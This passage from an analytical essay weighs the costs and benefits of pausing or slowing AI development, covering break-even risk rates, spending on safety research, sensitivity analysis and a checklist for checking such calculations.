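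A pause that ends on a condition also needs someone who can judge when the condition is met. Carlsmith calls halting progress *red-lighting* and approving further steps *green-lighting*, and considers the second harder to arrange internationally. Countries may have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether a system is safe, which could concentrate AI development in fewer hands. He accepts that governments might agree on a halt first and an approval process later, but if the halt can't last long, they will need that process quickly. He still thinks it is important to build the ability to stop before anyone knows whether stopping will be necessary.

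### Whether AI development would restart

In November 2026 wolajacy argued on economic grounds that stopping AI now could mean losing it for a very long time. On this account, the falling price of computing power and the growth of investment drive AI forward. Prices fall steadily over decades, while investment depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors might not come back, and AI would then advance only as fast as hardware became cheaper.

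This is a good reason to expect a slump, but not a permanent one. If the next major system needs 100 times as much computing power as companies can afford after investors leave, and the price of computing halves every two years, hardware progress alone would close the gap in about 13 years. Roughly a tenth of the people alive today would die in that time. For people alive today, an even chance that a one-year pause turns into such a slump would therefore be as bad as a rise of four to five percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. That is more than twice the harm from a 2% chance of a permanent ban. Safety research could offset some of this harm if its funding survived the slump.

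Katja Grace, writing 20 days earlier, doubted that a halt would last that long, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits. She compared those who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She thought they trusted the present generation with the decision far more than they trusted later ones, for no good reason. She also called the stakes of regulating too much "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little, and expected badly aimed rules mostly to cause unintended slowing.

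Grace is probably right that a ban wouldn't last forever, but a 50-year halt would still outlast about half of the people alive today. A 2% chance of such a halt is therefore about as bad for them, as a group, as one percentage point of extinction risk. A 100-year halt would be as bad for nearly all of them as a permanent one.

Future generations lose much less from a long halt than people alive today do. If other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a 100-year halt and launching AI afterward. A 2% chance of such a halt therefore lowers humanity's chance of surviving to launch AI by only about 0.2 percentage points. This makes Grace's comparison of the stakes convincing for someone who counts future people. It is much weaker on a person-affecting view if AI would provide very long lives, because people alive today may die before the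 halt ends.

### Paying for safety

A government that wants to lower the risk can also spend more on safety research. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making AI safer. He starts with the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person, about $85,000.

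How much of this a government should actually spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the extinction risk after a society has spent *n* years' worth of its output is

*δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*n*]

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of that share that spending one full year's output would remove. In his main example, Jones sets *δ*₀ to 1% and both *φ* and *ξ* to a half. He assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years of spending, and that people discount the future by 1% a year, have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 for consumption, and give no weight to future generations.

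With these inputs, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also solves the model 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of output across these runs. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of them and zero in another third, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Counting future people, in a number equal to those alive now, raises the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raises it to 20.7%.

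These figures are inconsistent. Jones calculates that cutting a 1% risk to 0.5%, the lowest it can go, would be worth 60% of one year's output. But spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's output and cuts the risk only to 0.67%. The model seems to include ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

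Counting ten years on both sides changes the main example. At a 1% risk, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending is zero. The 8.3% figure then applies to a 5% risk, and the 15.8% figure to a 10% risk. The averages from the random runs would also fall.

The case for large spending still holds for anyone who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers. It may also hold at 1%, because Jones could be too pessimistic about how much risk spending can remove. It is hard to believe that spending a whole year of American output would remove only half of the removable risk. If that spending removed 99% of it, the best spending at a 1% risk would be about 2% of output a year.

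Jones has since made his wording more cautious. In January 2025 he wrote that spending at least 1% of output was optimal in most of his scenarios, and in a March revision that it "can be justified". Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would also slow AI down a little.

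About three million Americans die each year. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $30 trillion, or nearly a year of US output. If AI would have saved them all, a one-year delay costs that much. A safety programme that removed the same risk for $3 trillion would cost a tenth as much as the delay.

Spending doesn't change the break-even rate, but it changes how much risk a delay can remove. Suppose the risk is 10% and a year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A one-year delay then lowers the risk by one percentage point and passes the simple test. If a spending programme first cuts the risk to 5%, the same delay lowers it by only half a point and fails. But if the programme also doubles the pace of research, the delay lowers the risk by a full point and passes. Spending weakens the case for waiting when it only reduces risk quickly, but can strengthen it when it makes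 researchers more productive.

### The argument from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue for far more spending without relying on the value of future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They then combine Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. Since at least five in nine people would die in such an event, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

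At $10 million a life, this risk is again worth about $100,000 per American. AI accounts for a little over half of it, since Ord's 10% estimate for this century implies that an American has about a 0.6% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in the next decade, worth nearly $60,000. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative and that the danger may not be constant over the century. If superintelligence is likely within the decade, spreading Ord's 10% evenly over 100 years greatly understates the near-term risk.

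Shulman and Thornley's political argument bears on the choice between the person-affecting and total views. They argue that if governments treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters wouldn't accept. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, already a standard government tool, would reduce existential risk almost as much. They would leave longtermists (people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future) to persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges that could help civilisation recover.

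Cost-benefit analysis can settle much of the argument about safety budgets but leave the argument about pauses open. A budget of a few hundred billion dollars can pass the test whether or not future people count. Under the simple rule, a one-year pause that lowers the risk by 0.3 points fails if only people alive today count, but it passes easily if the calculation also includes ten times as many future lives.

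Several of the measures Shulman and Thornley discuss would also make waiting safer, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and safer laboratories. For someone who counts a very large number of future lives, halving the background risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% a year would halve the fall in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay.

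### Delaying only general systems

Ralston thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars are worth building during a halt. He also wants people to make fuller use of existing models, whose benefits have only begun to spread. If these tools prevented a share *a* of the deaths that general superintelligence would prevent, the break-even rate would be multiplied by (1 − *a*). If they prevented half, the simple rule's 0.77 points would fall to 0.39, and the middle estimate of 0.19 would fall to about 0.1.

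The share may be much smaller than that. Predicting a protein's shape is a narrow task, but planning a research programme, interpreting failed experiments and designing trials require broad abilities. A system with all these abilities might be close to the general system that the pause was meant to prevent. Specialised systems can also be dangerous, since a model that designs antiviral drugs may help someone design a virus. A selective delay therefore works best if most of the medical gains come from tools with narrow abilities, and nobody knows whether they will.

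In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a slowdown to let work on preventing the risks keep up, and he expects that progress would still seem fast. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows the harm a delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Two years at half speed delay the launch by one year, the same as a one-year halt. During a slowdown, though, companies would continue to release useful systems, and safety researchers would have new ones to study. Investors would also have less reason to leave, which answers part of wolajacy's worry. But a slowdown keeps adding new dangers while researchers work on the old ones. A halt stops what Gan calls the step hazard, the danger of moving to stronger systems, while a slowdown only spreads it over more time.

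### Paying for research on ageing

Research on ageing doesn't need to achieve much to be worth paying for, so Habryka's doubt that money can buy medical progress on demand matters less than it seems. Lowering the American death rate by 1% would save 30,000 lives a year. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $300 billion, or about 1% of US output. If we instead value each year of life gained, and the people saved are old and have ten years left, the death rate would have to fall by about 4% to justify spending that much.

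The time ageing research takes is a more serious objection than its cost. It takes decades to show that a treatment for ageing works, so a programme that begins at the start of a two-year pause will save hardly anyone before the pause ends. But if AI's treatments would reach patients ten years after the launch, the deaths caused by a pause would also occur about ten years later, which gives ageing research time to prevent some of them.

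The research would also help people if a pause never ended. If medicine had a 10% chance of curing ageing without advanced AI within the lifetimes of people alive today, a 2% chance of a permanent ban would be as bad for them as about 1.7 points of extinction risk, instead of 1.9. With a 50% chance of a cure, the figure would be about one point. If the cure arrived before the launch and brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the simple break-even rate would fall from 0.77 points to about 0.07.

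## Testing which inputs change the answer

Most inputs to a break-even calculation are guesses, so it helps to know which ones could reverse the answer. To find out, we can work through one calculation, then change the inputs and see how the answer differs.

### A complete calculation for one year

The base case covers a one-year delay and counts only people alive today. It measures everything in life-years at today's standard of living, and uses middle values for most inputs:

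- The delay affects a year in which 70 million of today's people die. A timely launch would have prevented 22% of those deaths (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, from the middle column of the earlier example).
- Each person saved gains 20 years.
- AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and risk aversion over income is γ = 2.
- The catastrophe risk at launch is 5%, the median answer in Grace's survey, here treated as a risk of extinction.
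- Safety work halves the risk in five years, which means removing 13% of it in the first.
- The pause ends on time.

The calculation then has five steps.

1. The delay causes 15.4 million deaths, or 0.19% of the world's population. Each victim loses 20 years, which are worth about 23 of today's years because people will be richer by then. Spread over everyone alive, the loss is 16 days per person.
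2. The lost growth is equivalent to 0.13 life-years, or 47 days per person. That makes 63 days in total.
3. The later launch carries a risk of 4.35%. People lose the 63 days only if it succeeds, so the expected loss is 60 days. If it fails, they have at least had an extra year of life by waiting, which is worth 16 days on average. The net loss is 44 days.
4. A catastrophe would destroy 40 years per person, worth 45 at today's value, and a 29% chance of 20 more. Together these come to 51.9 life-years, or about 18,950 days.
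5. Dividing 44 by 18,950 gives a break-even rate of 0.23 percentage points.

If *q* is the risk after the delay, *L* the loss from a year's delay when the launch succeeds, and *V* the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, the whole calculation is

break-even rate = [(1 − *q*) × *L* − *q*]/*V*

The year of safety work lowers the risk by 0.65 percentage points, nearly three times the reduction needed to break even. The delay therefore produces a net gain of about 78 days of life per person.

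The subtracted *q* accounts for the extra year people live by waiting if the launch then kills them. Leaving it out would raise the rate to 0.32 points.

Including a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would add about 0.1 points, and the delay would still pass.

### Changing one input at a time

The British government requires this kind of test for its spending proposals. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to calculate at least the *switching values* of their preferred option. A switching value is the level at which an input would stop the option being worthwhile. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project needs an initial investment of £2 million and remains worthwhile until the investment reaches £2.58 million. Officials can ask how likely a 29% overrun is, which is easier than judging the whole project.

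The table does the same for the delay, changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their base values. The inputs that change the break-even rate most come first.

| Input and base value | Range tested | Break-even rate across the range | Where the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch, 5% | 1% to 50% | 0.31 to −0.65 points | Delay fails below 2.2% |
| Risk aversion over income, γ = 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.91 to 0.12 points | Delay fails below about 1.2 |
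| Years gained per death avoided, 20 | 10 to 1,400 | 0.21 to 0.58 points | No flip |
| Chance of a permanent halt, zero | 0% to 2% | 0.23 to 0.52 points | Delay fails above 2.9%, outside the range |
| Growth with AI, 10% | 2.1% to 30% | 0.00 to 0.27 points | No flip |
| Future lives counted, none | None to ten times today's population | 0.23 to 0.01 points | No flip |
| Share of deaths a timely launch prevents, 22% | 3% to 73% | 0.19 to 0.35 points | No flip |
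| Rate of safety progress, 13% a year | 2% to 62% | 0.22 to 0.29 points | Delay fails below 4.5% |

A negative break-even rate means that waiting a year is worthwhile even if the risk rises slightly in the meantime. In the base case, the rate is negative when the risk at launch is above about 17%, because higher incomes and 20 extra years of life for some people aren't worth that risk. If AI would cure ageing, the rate is still positive at a 50% risk, at about 0.26 percentage points.

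The rate of safety progress can reverse the decision, even though it comes last in the table. It barely changes the reduction in risk needed to break even, but it changes the reduction achieved from 0.1 points at the low end to 3.1 at the high end. The share of deaths prevented has more effect on the break-even rate but never changes the decision. Looking only at the break-even rate would therefore lead someone to focus on the wrong input.

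The ranking also depends on the range used for each input. If the range for risk at launch were only 1% to 10%, the break-even rate would run from 0.31 to 0.14 points, and this input would drop from first place to sixth. Future lives rank low because the table measures changes in percentage points. They cut the rate to about a twentieth, which is one of the largest effects when measured as a ratio.

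Some much-debated inputs, such as the discount rate, have little effect on the answer. HM Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% a year, less than half its usual rate. Applying 1.5% to the base case raises the break-even rate only from 0.23 to 0.26 points.

### Changing inputs together

A table like this one can still make a result look more robust than it is. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) use geometry to explain why in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. Suppose a model has three uncertain inputs, and each combination of their values is a point in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. For the eight inputs in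 the table, the same calculation gives 1.6%.

When inputs reinforce each other, testing them one at a time can miss combinations that change the answer. If AI cures ageing, the break-even rate is 0.58 points, and if a timely launch would prevent 73% of deaths, it is 0.35. Both are below the 0.65 points that the year of safety work achieves, so the delay is still justified under either change alone. Together, the two changes raise the break-even rate to 0.77 points, and the delay is no longer justified.

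Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying all the inputs at once, for instance by running the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They suspect that some analysts avoid this because an honest range of results may be embarrassingly wide, and that others narrow the input ranges until the results look acceptable. However, drawing each input separately will combine values that don't belong together.

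The most important example for AI is the link between benefits and danger. Jones writes that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the cases where it could raise living standards most. A system that can redesign human biology may be harder to control than one that only finds better drugs.

To see how much this matters, suppose AI is equally likely to be modest, as in the base case, or powerful enough to cure ageing and prevent 73% of deaths. The risk at launch is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, so it averages 5%. The table shows how many life-years per person a one-year delay gains or loses.

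| | Risk at launch 1% | Risk at launch 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | −0.10 | +0.52 |
| Powerful AI | −8.5 | +5.4 |

If the risk doesn't depend on the kind of AI, all four cases are equally likely. The delay then loses an average of 0.65 life-years, so launching now is better. If the powerful AI always carries the 9% risk and the modest AI the 1% risk, only two of the cases are possible, and the delay gains an average of 2.7 life-years. Delaying is then better, even though every input has the same average as before.

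Even a fairly weak link can change the answer. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance that the powerful AI is the dangerous one rises from 50% to 60%.

Jones's direction seems more plausible for the risk before any safety work, but the link could run the other way. A more capable system could help researchers find its own flaws, and perhaps only a well-controlled system could produce reliable medicine. If powerful AI always carried the lower risk, the delay would lose about 4 life-years per person. Assuming either direction is better than assuming no link without saying so.

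Other pairs of inputs need the same care. A powerful AI would probably bring faster growth as well as longer lives, and a high risk often goes with slow safety progress. If that powerful AI carries a 25% risk and safety progress is 2% a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The break-even rate is 0.59 points a year, so the delay falls just short despite the high risk.

### Why average inputs can mislead

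*Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* (Madan, Ades and colleagues, 2014) explains when an analyst can replace each uncertain input with its average and calculate the result just once. The paper deals with medical decisions and uses a treatment for children with severe malaria as its example. Averages work if the result is a sum of terms in which each uncertain input appears only as a simple multiplier, and if the inputs that multiply each other are independent. The answer can be wrong if those inputs are correlated or if any input has a nonlinear effect on the result.

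A year's delay lowers the risk by the initial risk multiplied by the yearly rate of safety progress, so a correlation between the two changes the result. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard, with a 9% risk and 2% yearly progress, or easy, with a 1% risk and 24% progress. The risk then falls by 0.18 points in the hard case and 0.24 in the easy one, an average of 0.21. Multiplying the average risk of 5% by the average progress of 13%, as the base case does, gives a fall of 0.65 points. With the base case's other inputs, this correlation turns a gain of about 80 days per person from the delay into a loss of about three.

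Replacing an uncertain input with its average can mislead, even when the inputs are uncorrelated, if the result is not a linear function of that input. If progress cuts the risk by 13% a year, a quarter of the original risk is left after a ten-year delay. If the yearly cut is equally likely to be 2% or 24%, the average is still 13%, but the share left is either 82% or 6%, which averages 44%. Using the average rate therefore makes a long delay look much safer than it is.

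Averaging the break-even rates is also wrong, because a percentage point of risk is not worth the same in every case. One point is worth about half a life-year per person if the AI is modest, and more than 12 life-years if it is powerful. In the four cases of modest and powerful AI, the break-even rates are 0.31, 0.16, 0.80 and 0.74 points, which average 0.50. The risk falls by 0.65 points on average, so the delay appears worthwhile. But if the four cases are equally likely, the delay loses an average of 0.65 life-years per person. The correct method is to calculate the gain or loss in each case and then average those.

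Summaries that ignore rare outcomes are even worse. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often fail to capture rare but extreme losses. Officials sometimes plan for a cost that they expect 90% of projects to stay below. A summary with the same cutoff would leave out a 5% chance of extinction.

### What it would be worth to learn more

A decision-maker who is unsure of an input may be able to study it before choosing. Madan and colleagues measure the benefit as how much better the decision would be, on average, if the answer were known. This benefit is called the *expected value of perfect information* when all the uncertainty is removed, and the *expected value of partial perfect information* when it is removed for only some inputs. The partial value is the most that any study of those inputs could be worth.

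Information has value only if it might change the decision. In the base case, learning the share of deaths a launch would prevent is worth nothing, because delaying is better at every value in the range. Learning the rate of safety progress could change the decision. If the rate is equally likely to be 2% or 24% a year, waiting is better on average, but launching would be better at 2%. Knowing the true rate would gain an average of 12 days of life per person, or about 260 million life-years for the world.

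The four-case example has much more at stake. When the kind of AI and the risk are independent, launching now is the best choice without further information.

| What the decision-maker learns first | Average gain, life-years per person |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI is modest or powerful | 0.11 |
| Whether the risk is 1% or 9% | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 |

Once the decision-maker knows the risk, learning how powerful the AI is would not change the decision. They should wait if the risk is 9% and launch if it is 1%, whichever kind of AI it is. A study of the risk could therefore be worthwhile even if it delayed the launch for a while. A month's delay loses roughly 0.05 life-years per person in this example, far less than the 1.5 at stake.

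But real studies don't give perfect answers. One of Bostrom's safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, would be worth only 0.11 life-years here. Both the safer and the more dangerous system would nearly always pass, so a pass barely changes the odds between them. A failure raises the chance that the risk is 9% from one half to nine tenths, but it happens only one time in 20.

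Gan's model gives another estimate of what knowledge is worth. Under his main policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services because the policy has to work even if safety research is less productive than he assumes. If a regulator knew that his assumption was right, 7.5 months of safety work before development resumed would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

Waiting also keeps a choice open, since people can end a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. HM Treasury recommends *real options analysis* for decisions that are uncertain and hard to reverse. This method assigns a value to being able to decide later, with more information. It adds to the case for a delay only if researchers will learn something during the wait. HM Treasury also warns that the method needs probabilities for each scenario, which can make the result look more precise than it is.

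### A checklist for someone else's calculation

- See whether the alternative to launching now is launching later or never launching. Otherwise Bostrom's 97% cutoff could pass for an argument against a one-year delay.
- Find out whether the starting risk is an estimate or a lower bound. Barnett's eight-to-one result against a ten-year pause came from using Nanda's lower bound.
- Compare the assumed death rate with the actual 0.77% a year. Bostrom's 2.5% cut one best wait from 11 years to eight months.
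- Check whether "catastrophe" means extinction or loss of control. If half of humanity would survive a takeover, applying the simple 0.77-point threshold to takeover risk approves delays that need to achieve twice as much.
- Convert the assumed value of a life-year into dollars. A value of about $17 million lies behind Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit on acceptable risk.
- Make sure that costs and benefits cover the same number of years, and that each death appears only once. Jones's recommended safety spending of 15.8% of output falls to zero at a 1% risk when both sides cover ten years.
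- Ask whether the largest benefits come with the risks that belong to them. Treating the two as independent turned a gain of 2.7 life-years per person into a loss of 0.65.
- If a computer found the best plan, ask whether it tried very different ones. Houlden's first program missed a 15-year pause because it stopped at the best plan nearby.
- Look for the switching values. A report that gave only the base case's 0.23 points would hide the fact that the delay fails under log utility, or if a year of research removes less than 4.5% of the risk.
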